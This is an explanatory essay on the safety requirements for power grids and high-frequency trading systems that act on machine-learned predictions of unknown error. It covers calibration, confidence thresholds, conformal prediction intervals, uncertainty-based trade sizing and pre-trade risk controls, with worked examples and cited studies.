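# Safety requirements for critical systems and high-frequency trading that act on machine-learned predictions of unknown error

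## What it means to act on a prediction whose error is unknown

Many systems that people depend on now use machine-learned forecasts. Grid operators use machine learning to estimate electricity demand, trading firms use it to predict prices a moment ahead, and developers of self-driving cars use it to track other road users. The forecasts are often good but never exact, and the size of each error becomes known only after the system has acted. The safety problem is to decide what regulators, engineers and owners should require of a system before they let it act on such forecasts.

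A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written out as rules. The *unknown error* of a prediction is the gap between the prediction and the truth on the current input. Nobody can know this error when the system must act. A *critical system* is one whose failure can kill people, cut off an essential service or cause very large losses. The failure of a power grid can do all three. *High-frequency trading*, in which programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds or less based on short-term price predictions, is critical mainly because its failure can cause very large losses.

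### From past data to a prediction

Suppose an engineer wants to forecast electricity demand. She collects records of past hours, each pairing what the operator knew beforehand (temperature, time of day, recent demand) with the demand that followed. She picks a type of program with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A training procedure runs the program on the records, measures how far its outputs differ from the actual demand, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the average error. After many rounds, she freezes the numbers and tries the program on records she set aside, the *test data*. If the average error there is small, the program looks ready for use.

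Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the standard mathematics. Write x for the input, y for the truth, h(x) for the model's prediction and L for a penalty on the difference between them, such as the squared gap. The engineer would like the h with the smallest expected penalty, E[L(h(X), Y)], over all the cases the world might produce. She cannot compute that, because nobody has the true distribution of cases. So she minimises the average over her m records instead:

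(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the records come from the same distribution as future cases, then as m grows this average converges to the expected penalty, which is also an average.

### Why a good average says little about one input

A forecast that misses by 0.5% in ninety-nine hours and by 50% in the hundredth has an average error of just under 1%. A forecast that misses by 1% every hour has a slightly higher average error, but a grid operator would prefer it because it never misses by 50%.

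Real models show a milder version of the same thing. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026) trained two versions of one model to forecast California's electricity demand 24 hours ahead. Their average errors were almost the same, 3.69% and 3.84%. But to cover all but the worst 0.5% of shortfalls, an operator would have needed spare capacity equal to 14.2% of the forecast with the first version and 17.5% with the second. On a forecast of 30,000 MW, the difference is nearly 1,000 MW, the output of a large power station. Part of the reason is that the second version tended to forecast too low, and an average of absolute errors doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too low from those that are too high. This is a single test on a single stretch of data, by two employees of a company, but one case is enough to show that models with similar average errors can need different amounts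 of spare capacity.

Varshney gives several reasons why the average is not enough. The past records may come from different conditions than the present case. Even if the conditions match, some combinations of inputs are so rare that the records hold few examples or none, and there the output depends on the assumptions built into the program, with no evidence to correct them. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives an example from a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. If the data include one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without promotion, and nobody like him, the model's prediction for him is close to a guess, but it looks the same as any other prediction.

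The number of predictions also matters. Someone who uses a model on billions of clicks can judge it by its average error, but Varshney argues that a doctor who uses it on a handful of patients should care about the largest error. The penalty L also measures distance from the truth, not harm. Training usually penalizes a forecast 100 MW too high as much as one 100 MW too low, even if one would do more harm.

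### A price forecast that triggers an order

Most electronic markets keep a *limit order book*, a running list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. *Deep Learning Models Meet Financial Data Modalities* (2025) defines the spread as the gap between the lowest price any seller asks (the best ask) and the highest any buyer bids (the best bid), and the mid-price as the point halfway between them. With a best bid of 100.00 and a best ask of 100.02, the mid-price is 100.01. *Minimal Batch Adaptive Learning Policy Engine for Real-Time Mid-Price Forecasting* (2024) describes forecasting the mid-price as a crucial task in high-frequency trading.

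In *UQ-LOB*, Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) built a model of this type on 5.2 billion order-book events from the Kraken cryptocurrency exchange. The model takes in the last 512 events in the book, which span roughly three to thirteen seconds of trading on Kraken. One part of the model compresses these events into a short list of numbers, and another compares them with the 15 most recent stretches whose outcomes are already known. The model outputs a predicted price move over the next 5, 10 or 15 seconds, μ, and an estimate of its own likely error, σ, both in ticks (the smallest step a price can take).

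A trading program applies a rule to the forecast. If μ is +4 ticks and σ is 2, the ratio of 2 might exceed the threshold for sending a buy order. If σ is 8 instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the program doesn't trade. It has to send any order immediately, because the next event arrives on average 6 to 26 milliseconds later and the forecast starts to go out of date. The forecast's reliability also varies from moment to moment. For Bitcoin at five seconds, the model predicted the correct one of three outcomes (up, down or roughly unchanged) about 45% of the time overall, and about 57% of the time in the tenth of cases where its confidence was highest.

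Edward Manoharan and colleagues sent no orders and make no claim about profit. Their horizons are also long compared with those of the fastest firms, which go through the same steps in less time.

### A demand forecast that keeps generators running

Electricity is uneconomic to store in large quantities, as *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) notes, so generation has to match demand continuously. The operator therefore commits power stations ahead of time based on a forecast. Hong and Lee match forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead to the day-ahead market, four to six hours ahead to deciding which units to start, and one hour ahead to real-time dispatch, which sets how much each running plant produces.

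The one-hour forecast uses recent demand, the weather, the hour and the day of the week to predict demand in megawatts. The operator subtracts the wind and solar power it expects, and the remainder, the *net load*, determines how much other generation stays running. The operator also keeps *operating reserve*, which *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) defines as the headroom and footroom held back to absorb departures from the forecast. Headroom comes from running some plants below full output so that they can go up, and footroom comes from running some above their minimum so that they can come down.

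A grid operator has to choose how much reserve to hold before knowing how large the forecast error will be. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026) defines the deviation ε as actual net load minus forecast net load. The operator picks an upward reserve R_up and a downward reserve R_down so that ε lands between −R_down and R_up with a chosen probability, say 90%. When ε exceeds R_up, the system runs short of power, frequency can fall, and in the worst case the operator has to disconnect customers. When ε falls below −R_down, there is too much power, and the operator may have to switch off wind and solar farms.

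Some grid operators already use learned models to forecast demand and help set reserves. Hydro-Québec put neural networks into production for demand forecasting in October 2023 after five years of research, according to the trade outlet Verdict. In *Dynamic Reserve*, Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang (2026) describe how their employer MISO, which runs the grid in the central United States, uses learned forecasts of uncertainty to set requirements for one reserve product. Slides from Britain's grid operator, ESO (2024), describe models that recommend between 400 and 4,000 MW of reserve depending on wind, temperature and time of day. Around midday on a typical spring day, the models added about 350 MW to the baseline, compared with about 700 MW in the same half-hour on a stormy day.

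### Where the two cases differ

A single wrong price forecast usually costs a trading firm little. If the firm buys and the price drops a few ticks, it loses that amount plus fees. A trader can be wrong on a large share of orders and still make money, so the average result is a fair guide to a long run of small, separate bets. The average is no longer a fair guide when the same mistake repeats over thousands of orders before anybody checks, because the errors add up instead of cancelling. On a power grid, the harm depends on the direction of the error. Hong and Lee point out that a forecast above actual demand wastes fuel and money but rarely threatens the system, while a forecast below it can force the operator to buy emergency power, often at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour, or to start rolling blackouts.

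The time people have to step in differs even more. Nobody can review a trading order that leaves within milliseconds. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that the only usable safeguards on this timescale are those that halt operations, like the dead man's switch that stops a train when the driver lets go. A person can set limits beforehand and turn the program off, but cannot judge each forecast. A grid operator who sees demand climbing past the one-hour forecast has minutes, which is enough to call on reserve or start a fast plant. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, accordingly presents learned models as support for human operators, who still make the decisions.

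A price prediction can be checked within seconds, and thousands of outcomes a day allow quick correction. A forecast of next-hour demand can be checked after an hour, 24 times a day. Day-ahead planning is slower still. In the Texas set-up that Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues study, Monday's outcomes first affect the reserve schedule for Wednesday. Even fast feedback gives limited reassurance, because it mostly covers ordinary conditions. A market panic or a record heat wave may come once in several years, so a model's record can contain millions of outcomes and no such event.

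A trading firm's losses fall first on the firm and its owners, who chose the model and would have kept the profits. They reach other people if the firm cannot meet its obligations or if its orders disrupt the market. A blackout harms grid customers directly, and they had no say in the choice of forecast. They also pay for excess caution, since their bills include the cost of idle reserve. This difference in who bears the losses seems to be the best reason to allow trading firms some room for their own judgement about risk and grid operators much less.

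### Four terms

A model has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the events it gives an 80% probability happen. For forecasts given as ranges, the equivalent measure is *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the predicted interval. Edward Manoharan and colleagues found that their model's 68% intervals contained the truth almost exactly 68% of the time, but its 95% intervals contained it only about 90.5% of the time, so the truth fell outside them nearly twice as often as it should have. The 68% result also pools seven cryptocurrencies. Coverage for the individual currencies differed from 68% by nearly five percentage points on average, and these deviations cancelled out in the total. Calibration, like accuracy, is measured over a group of predictions, and it can be good for the whole group but poor for parts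 of it.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was fitted to and those it is used in. In the Bitcoin data, the price stayed roughly still over five seconds in 70% of the training cases but in only 27% of the test cases, which came just weeks later. The Texas forecast errors from 2022 to 2025 also shifted, as their spread varied by season and their average varied from year to year.

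An *operating domain* is the stated range of conditions in which a model may be used, such as temperatures between −10 and 40 °C with all major power lines in service. It is useful because a machine can check the temperature without knowing the forecast error. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system, and the process that produces them. A good test score is only part of the evidence, which also includes sources such as outside review and monitoring after launch.

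### Risk and uncertainty

Varshney, following the safety theorists Möller and Hansson, defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful events, where an unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity passes some threshold. Under *risk*, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, so one can calculate an expected loss. Under *uncertainty*, the probabilities are themselves unknown or only partly known. Training on past data reduces only risk. For example, thousands of past afternoons are enough to estimate how often electricity demand on an ordinary spring afternoon exceeds the forecast by 5%, but not how the forecast will perform in a record heat wave with more rooftop solar than ever before.

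Some decision theorists reply that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge the objection but keep the distinction. The disagreement may matter less in practice, because someone who assigns the record heat wave a probability of 1% is still guessing and would presumably want to know how bad things could get if the guess is wrong. To address this, Varshney proposes labeling the unknown conditions θ and choosing the model whose worst shortfall, max over θ of R(h, θ) − R*(θ), is smallest, where R(h, θ) is the model's expected penalty under conditions θ and R*(θ) is the lowest expected penalty any model could achieve under them. The chosen model is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary days, and someone still has to decide which conditions θ may include.

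High-frequency trading has features of both kinds of application that Varshney distinguishes. Consequential applications, such as medical diagnosis, have little data and harmful errors, while large-scale ones, such as ranking news stories, have plentiful data and harmless errors. A trading model has plentiful data, but its errors can cause ruinous losses, and its data come from past markets, which may differ from the current one.

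### Five views and three questions

Some would let a system act only when its stated confidence has matched past outcomes and is high enough for the decision. Others accept that predictions go wrong and would cap the damage with hard limits on orders in markets and simpler, verified fallbacks in machines and power plants. Those with a stricter view would not rely on a model until its developer has demonstrated a failure rate low enough for the harm at stake. Banking practice has favoured validation, in which people other than the developers check that the model works for its intended use. Still others would confine each model to a stated operating domain and keep a human operator in charge of the result.

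These views differ on whether stated confidence still holds when conditions change, which is when people need it most. They also differ on whether the large losses on record, many of which involved no machine learning, came from wrong predictions or from missing limits, and on whether making each firm or plant safe is enough to make the whole market or grid safe.

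## Act only when the model's confidence justifies it

Many learned models attach a probability to each prediction. A system can act when this probability is above a threshold, and otherwise do nothing or pass the case to a person or a simpler program. The right threshold depends on what the system gains from a correct prediction and loses from a wrong one. Proponents of this approach would require developers to show, before a system starts operating, that the probabilities match how often the predictions are correct and that the threshold reflects these gains and losses.

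### The threshold for acting

Suppose a trading program can place a bet that gains g if the forecast is right and loses l if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the forecast is right. The average result of the bet is

p·g − (1 − p)·l

This is positive when p·(g + l) is greater than l, so the program should bet only if

p > l / (g + l)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is four times the gain (g = 1, l = 4), the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

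The rule requires the true p, but the program only has the model's estimate. If the estimate is 0.85, the program calculates an expected profit of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25 per trade, so it trades. If such forecasts are right only 75% of the time, it actually earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 per trade on average. Over 10,000 trades, the firm expects to make 2,500 but loses about 2,500. It can detect this error only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

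The best argument for requiring calibration is that it rules out this kind of loss. If the model is calibrated, 85% of the forecasts with a stated probability of 0.85 are right, so those trades earn +0.25 on average. The same reasoning applies at every level above 0.8, so the trades as a whole make money on average. This holds even if the model has little skill, though such a model will rarely output a probability above 0.8, so the program will rarely trade. The requirement also still works when the stakes change. If the loss falls from 4 to 2, the threshold falls to 0.67, and the model doesn't need retraining. A limit on order size caps the loss on a bad bet but doesn't help anyone decide whether to make the bet.

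*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a live trading strategy that follows a version of this rule on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens. A buyer at the ask price a gains 1 − a if the event happens and loses a if it doesn't, so the threshold l/(g + l) equals a. Similarly, betting against the event is worthwhile only if its probability is below the bid price. If the bid is 0.60, the ask is 0.63 and the model's probability is 0.62, the strategy doesn't trade. But the rule leaves no margin for error in the model's probability. If the ask is 0.63 and the model outputs 0.65 when the true probability is 0.62, the program will make a trade that loses money on average.

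A grid operator can't decline to act, because it has to schedule generation every hour, but it can use similar reasoning to decide how much reserve to hold. Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs $10 for the hour and each missing megawatt costs $1,000. Another megawatt of reserve is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 1%, so the operator should add reserve until the probability of a shortfall drops to 1%. If the forecast puts that probability at 1% but it is really 3%, the operator will stop too early, because the next megawatt would have saved an average of $30 and cost $10.

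### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

To check calibration, an engineer collects predictions with known outcomes and groups them by stated probability, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. She then draws a *reliability diagram*, which plots the share of correct predictions in each group against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. In the trading example, the group at 0.85 would lie ten percentage points below the diagonal. Banks run a related check when they compare their loss forecasts with actual losses.

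*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If group b holds n_b of the n predictions, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share correct in b − average stated probability in b|

A program can lose money even when its model has a low ECE. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts. It gives 900 of them a probability of 0.60, and 60% of those are right. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.85, and 75% are right. The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, which looks excellent. But with a threshold of 0.8, the program trades only on the 100 overconfident forecasts and loses 25 in total. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) presents reliability diagrams because they show calibration across the whole range of confidence, while a score only summarizes it. A sensible requirement would apply to the predictions the system acts on, not to the average over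 all of them.

The number of outcomes an engineer needs to check a model's probabilities depends on the threshold for acting. If a model's probability of 0.85 is accurate, about 85 of 100 forecasts at that level should be correct, give or take four. A count of 75 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But if a wrong action costs 999 times what a right one gains, the threshold is 0.999. A model that outputs 0.9995 but is right 99.8% of the time would then lose money, and it would make about four errors in 2,000 forecasts instead of the expected one. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, so the check is weakest when mistakes are most expensive.

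*Neural networks*, which are learned models built from layers of simple adjustable units, are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had become worse even as networks made fewer errors, and that a simple correction called *temperature scaling* often works best. A network that chooses between several outcomes computes a score z for each, then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all outcomes. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T before this conversion. If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together and the network's confidence falls. The engineer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out outcomes, without changing the rest of the network.

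If a network with two outcomes, up and down, scores up 1.73 higher than down, the probability of up is 0.85. Dividing the scores by T = 1.58 reduces the difference to 1.10 and the probability to 0.75, which is how often such forecasts were right in the trading example. A forecast now needs a probability of about 0.90 before scaling to pass the threshold of 0.8, so the program no longer makes the losing trades at 0.85.

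According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), the best temperature T is typically above 1, because networks tend to be overconfident. How T is chosen may not matter much. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a different method, and on one image-recognition test its reliability diagram was indistinguishable from temperature scaling's. However, a single T cannot correct a model that is overconfident about one currency and underconfident about another.

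### Declining to act

So far the examples have assumed that passing up a prediction carries no penalty. C. K. Chow worked out the more general case in a 1970 paper on pattern-recognition programs, which Edward Manoharan and colleagues cite for their work on cryptocurrency forecasts. Suppose a program's penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for passing the case to a person. An answer that is correct with probability p has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the program should answer only if 1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c. If the penalty for asking a person is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is again 0.8.

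The same cost changes the threshold in the trading rule to (l − c)/(g + l). With g = 1 and l = 4, the threshold is 0.8 if declining costs nothing and 0.7 if it costs 0.5. As the cost of declining rises, a system following the rule acts on less certain predictions. A trading program can usually decline at no cost by sending no order, but a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot stop safely just because its model is unsure what is ahead. The rule therefore offers much protection only to systems that have something safe to do instead.

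Abstention also needs a confidence measure that separates good predictions from bad ones. Edward Manoharan and colleagues tested theirs by discarding the less confident forecasts and scoring the rest. They used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model catches most of the rises (or falls) and is usually right when it predicts one. For forecasts five seconds ahead, the average F1 for rises and falls was 0.42 over all forecasts and 0.57 over the most confident tenth. They also built a version that outputs probabilities for up, down and roughly unchanged. For Bitcoin, its predictions were right 48% of the time overall and 68% of the time in the most confident tenth. If fees are small, a 68% hit rate could justify a trade whose possible gain and loss are equal, but not one that risks $4 to gain $1.

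The study's most striking results are harder to use because they cover only the third of cases with the largest price moves, which a trader can't identify beforehand. For these cases, F1 reached 0.88 for falls and 0.83 for rises among the most confident 1% of forecasts, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. The study also doesn't compare its confidence measure with simpler ones, such as the underlying network's own probabilities, so it is unclear how much the more complex measure helps.

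Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a model separates good predictions from bad ones. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.75 to each of 200 trades, but half of them are right 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. The model is calibrated, since 75% of the 200 are right. If g = 1 and l = 2, the threshold is 0.67 and the program takes all 200 trades. The better half earns 0.85 per trade and the worse half loses 0.35. The total is positive, as expected from a calibrated model, but the program would have earned much more by skipping the worse half. Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis on abstention, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes the general point that calibration cannot by itself correct errors in how a model ranks its predictions. A trading firm may not mind, since it keeps the total, but in a power grid the worse half might be the predictions made on stormy days.

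Rabanser also shows that whoever controls a model can manipulate its confidence while keeping its accuracy high. This can hide errors or deny people a service under the pretence of caution. His defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic checks on the model's computations. An audit can catch artificially low confidence because a model that outputs 0.55 for cases it gets right 95% of the time will have points far above the diagonal of a reliability diagram. This suggests that a rule based on confidence needs an outside check, at least when the developer benefits from the result.

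### Trading more when the model is more confident

A trader can vary the size of a trade as well as decide whether to make it. Spears, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Investment sizing with deep learning prediction uncertainties for high-frequency Eurodollar futures trading*, tested whether a program does better if it makes larger trades when its model is more certain. Eurodollar futures are contracts on interest rates for US dollar deposits, not on the euro-dollar exchange rate. Spears and colleagues used quotes from every US trading day of 2018 for nine contracts with different maturities. They recorded all nine prices each time at least one had moved by 0.1 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Their networks used the last 100 records to predict the next.

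Each network estimated two kinds of uncertainty. It output an estimate of the random variation in prices along with the prediction itself. To measure doubt about the model, Spears and colleagues ran the network 30 times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and recorded how much the predictions differed. The total variance, σ², is the sum of the two. For a predicted price change μ, the program trades an amount

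α = μ / σ²

They derived this formula by maximising the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average profit divided by its standard deviation. For a set of independent trades with sizes αᵢ, the ratio is

S = Σ αᵢμᵢ / √(Σ αᵢ²σᵢ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to each αᵢ to zero gives trade sizes proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ², so doubling the uncertainty cuts the trade to a quarter. For example, a predicted move of 4 gives a size of 1 when σ = 2 and 1/16 when σ = 8.

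Spears and colleagues trained on the early months of 2018, tuned on the next month, tested on the month after, and then moved all three periods forward by a month, so that the test months ran from August to December. They tried a simple network and a more elaborate one that combined layers for local patterns with layers for sequences. One version of each network treated the errors on the nine contracts as unrelated, and the other modelled how those errors move together. The program traded only when the predicted move was at least 0.1 basis points. The table shows the Sharpe ratios over the five months, before trading costs.

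| Network | Same size for every trade | Sized by recent price volatility | Sized by the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, errors unrelated | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Simple, errors related | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| Elaborate, errors unrelated | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Elaborate, errors related | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.41 |

Sizing trades by the model's uncertainty gave the best result in every row, while sizing them by recent volatility did worse than trades of equal size in three of the four. So the benefit came from the model's own uncertainty estimate and not simply from trading less in volatile markets. However, the gains are small and come from one five-month period. In October, trades of equal size did better for all four networks.

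Trading costs are a bigger problem. Every strategy that Spears and colleagues compared lost money at a cost of 0.06 basis points per unit traded, well below the typical gap of 0.5 basis points between the bid and ask prices. They acknowledge this and suggest that the method could improve a larger strategy that has to trade anyway, such as one that continually offers to buy and sell, but they leave that for future work.

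They also considered sizing trades only by the uncertainty about the model, but dropped the idea because this estimate was sometimes so close to zero that the formula produced unreasonably large trades. A rule that divides by the uncertainty is most dangerous when the estimate is too low. A firm using such a rule would want a cap on trade size that doesn't depend on the model.

### An interval built from past errors

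Probabilities suit bets with a few possible outcomes. A grid operator wants a range in megawatts that will contain the demand 90% of the time. *Split conformal prediction* produces such a range from any forecasting model by looking at the size of its past errors. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. She fits the model on one set of past data and then freezes it.
2. She runs it on 99 other past cases and records the absolute error on each.
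3. She sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, which she calls q.
4. For each new forecast, she gives the range from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

If the 90th smallest error is 600 MW and the new forecast is 30,000 MW, the range runs from 29,400 to 30,600 MW. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives the general formula. With m held-out errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the engineer takes the k-th smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For m = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

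The proof assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. If there are no ties, it is at most q exactly when it ranks among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability, so the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

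The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or its errors to follow a bell curve. A bad model gets a wide range because its past errors are large. This is a big advantage over the approach of Edward Manoharan and colleagues, whose 95% intervals were too narrow because they assumed a bell curve. Large price moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, and the part of their training that corrected the intervals used only the average size of errors. They suggest conformal recalibration to fix this.

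### Why the guarantee is only an average

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all inputs, not for each one. Suppose 90% of hours are calm and 10% are stormy, and that forecast errors are always below 600 MW in calm hours and always above it in stormy ones. A range of ±600 MW will then contain actual demand in every calm hour and in no stormy one. Its coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the operator gets no protection in the hours when it is most useful. This happens because the basic method gives every forecast a range of the same width. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) points out this limitation.

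A coverage guarantee over all of a system's predictions may not hold for the ones it acts on. Suppose a trading program receives 1,000 forecasts with 90% intervals and trades only on the 150 whose intervals suggest a clear profit. About 100 of the intervals will miss the true value. The guarantee allows 60 of those misses to fall among the 150 trades, which would leave 60% coverage on the forecasts the program uses. The selection might even make this likely, since an overestimated price move looks more profitable than an accurate one.

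The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out errors. For one particular set of 99, the true coverage may be above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. For a set of 999, the standard deviation is about one point. More data easily reduces this variation, but not the difference between calm and stormy hours.

Finally, the values that fall outside a 90% range could all be above it, leaving the operator short of power. The engineer can limit misses on the high side by keeping the sign of each error. If the engineer sorts the 99 differences between actual and forecast demand from most negative to most positive and takes the 95th, actual demand will exceed the forecast by more than that amount at most 5% of the time. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging* notes that methods using signed errors predate conformal prediction, and that finance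 has used them to estimate possible losses since the 1990s.

Engineers can also let the width vary by using *conformalized quantile regression*, in which the model predicts a lower and an upper limit for each input, so the limits can be further apart on stormy days. The engineer then measures how far each held-out value fell outside its limits, counting distances for values inside as negative, and moves both limits outward by the 90th smallest of these distances (inward if it is negative). If the model has learned that storms are harder to forecast, coverage in stormy hours will improve, but the formal guarantee still applies only to average coverage.

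### Results for electricity demand and prices

Zhai and colleagues tested both methods on the day-ahead demand forecasts of New York's grid operator. Demand errors are clearly not exchangeable, because a day on which the forecast was too low is likely to be followed by another. Zhai and colleagues prove that coverage still approaches the target as the data grow, provided the series behaves the same way over time and the effect of each random shock fades quickly enough. They chose their design using data from 2005 to 2013 and then applied it once to data from January 2014 to August 2026, which is more convincing than adjusting a method until it fits. They recalculated the intervals daily, using 730 days of data to centre the forecast and the next 730 to set the width.

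The basic method needs only a list of past errors. Over 111,010 hours, its 90% intervals contained the actual demand 89.5% of the time and were about 1,017 MW wide on average. Conformalized quantile regression had the same coverage and slightly wider intervals, so varying the width didn't help there on average. But the basic method's coverage changed with conditions, from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. In 2016, demand fell outside the range in one hour in six, while an operator relying on the 90% figure would have expected one in ten.

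Other methods adjust the interval continually, widening it after misses and narrowing it after successes. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) compares several of them on electricity demand in Ordos, China. Its proposed method combines several adjustment rules, and it kept coverage near 90% with narrower intervals than an established single-rule method. When the researchers used only the rule that was performing best, the intervals became even narrower but coverage tended to fall.

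Electricity prices are more volatile than demand, and prediction intervals for them can be badly wrong without a conformal correction. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reviews a study by Kath and Ziel in which 90% intervals from a standard way of combining forecasts covered only 80.9% of prices. Their conformal intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3% but were wider. In another study it reviews, on Singapore prices, seasonal coverage ranged from 90.5% to 99.1% against a target of 90%. Intervals that cover 99% when the operator asked for 90% are safe but probably too wide, and the unnecessary caution costs money. *conformalForecast* (2026) notes that a 90% price interval helps with planning only if its coverage is close to 90% and it is narrow enough to distinguish levels of risk.

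### The objection that confidence is only a proxy

The literature on certifying aircraft and cars contains a more basic objection. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and illustrate the difficulty with two programmers who each write a program to compute the sine of a number. One uses a formula from calculus,

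sin(x) ≈ x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

for which mathematicians have proved that the error is never more than |x|¹¹/11!. At x = 1 this limit is less than a ten-millionth. At x = 6 it is about 9, and the program does go badly wrong there, with an output of about 7 for a function that never exceeds 1. But the programmer can work out the limit for any input before she uses the program, so she knows where not to trust it.

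The other programmer trains ten small neural networks on examples of the sine function and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. On test data, larger disagreements go with larger errors, so he decides to ignore predictions when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. Tambon and colleagues argue that he has no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold and no guarantee that the predictions he keeps are accurate. All ten networks learned from the same examples, so they may agree on the same mistake. The true uncertainty of a prediction is also unknown, so he cannot check his estimate against it directly.

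Researchers disagree on what calibration means for predictions of a quantity such as megawatts. Some require the predicted ranges to contain the right share of outcomes over the whole dataset. Others require the predicted uncertainty to match the typical size of the error at each level of uncertainty. A model can meet the first definition and fail the second, as the example of calm and stormy hours shows. A regulator who asked for calibrated forecasts would therefore have to say which definition applies.

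Tambon and colleagues call calibration crucial in safety-critical systems and suggest that high uncertainty should trigger a switch to a safer program or a human decision. But they argue that an uncertainty estimate that is usually informative doesn't meet the standard of certification, which requires evidence that a system will work properly in use.

Supporters of acting on calibrated confidence can reply that the stakes set the threshold. In the rule p > l/(g + l), the threshold depends only on the gain g and the loss l, which engineers can estimate without looking inside the model. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) takes this position, arguing that designers should weigh the consequences of failure against the chance of a wrong prediction, and that even bad predictions are useful when the distribution of their errors is well understood.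 In its example, an aircraft uses a learned model to locate the runway and must decide in time whether to land or abort. If the model's stated uncertainty is accurate, poor position estimates only make the aircraft abort more often, but if the model is overconfident, the aircraft may continue to a disastrous landing.

Engineers can use the conformal method to convert the disagreement between ten networks, which isn't a probability, into a form the rule can use. For each held-out case, they divide the error by the disagreement, then take the 90th smallest of the 99 results. Multiplying this number by the disagreement on a new input gives a range that widens when the networks disagree. The range has the same 90% guarantee under the same assumption. If the disagreement is a poor guide to the error, the ranges will be too wide in some cases and too narrow in others, but the overall coverage will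 hold. Kath and Ziel's method for electricity prices uses the same idea, with an estimate of local uncertainty in place of disagreement.

This answers the objection about the threshold but not the one about individual predictions. The conversion guarantees how often the ranges miss, while the error limit for the calculus formula applies to every input. A trading firm that makes thousands of small bets needs little more than a reliable frequency. For an aircraft on approach, the acceptable chance of a fatal error might be one in a million, so a guaranteed miss rate of 10% doesn't help. The conformal method can in principle guarantee one in a million, but the formula for k then requires at least 999,999 held-out errors. Collecting that many would take 114 years for an hourly demand forecast and 100 days for a price model that makes 10,000 forecasts a day, although forecasts made seconds apart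 are far from independent.

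## Limit what a wrong prediction can cost: controls on trading

A cap on a trading position works without any record of past errors. If a program may hold at most $20 million of one company's shares, a purchase based on a wrong forecast can lose at most $20 million, whether the model's stated confidence was 60% or 99.9%. Supporters of this approach want a trading firm to assume that any prediction may be wrong, decide how much it can afford to lose, and build automatic checks that block any order that would exceed that limit. Regulators call these checks *pre-trade controls* because they act before an order reaches the market.

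The case for controls on trading is largely that a faulty program can place many orders before anyone notices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the agency's rule on such controls, gives an example. A faulty program places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20 a share. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

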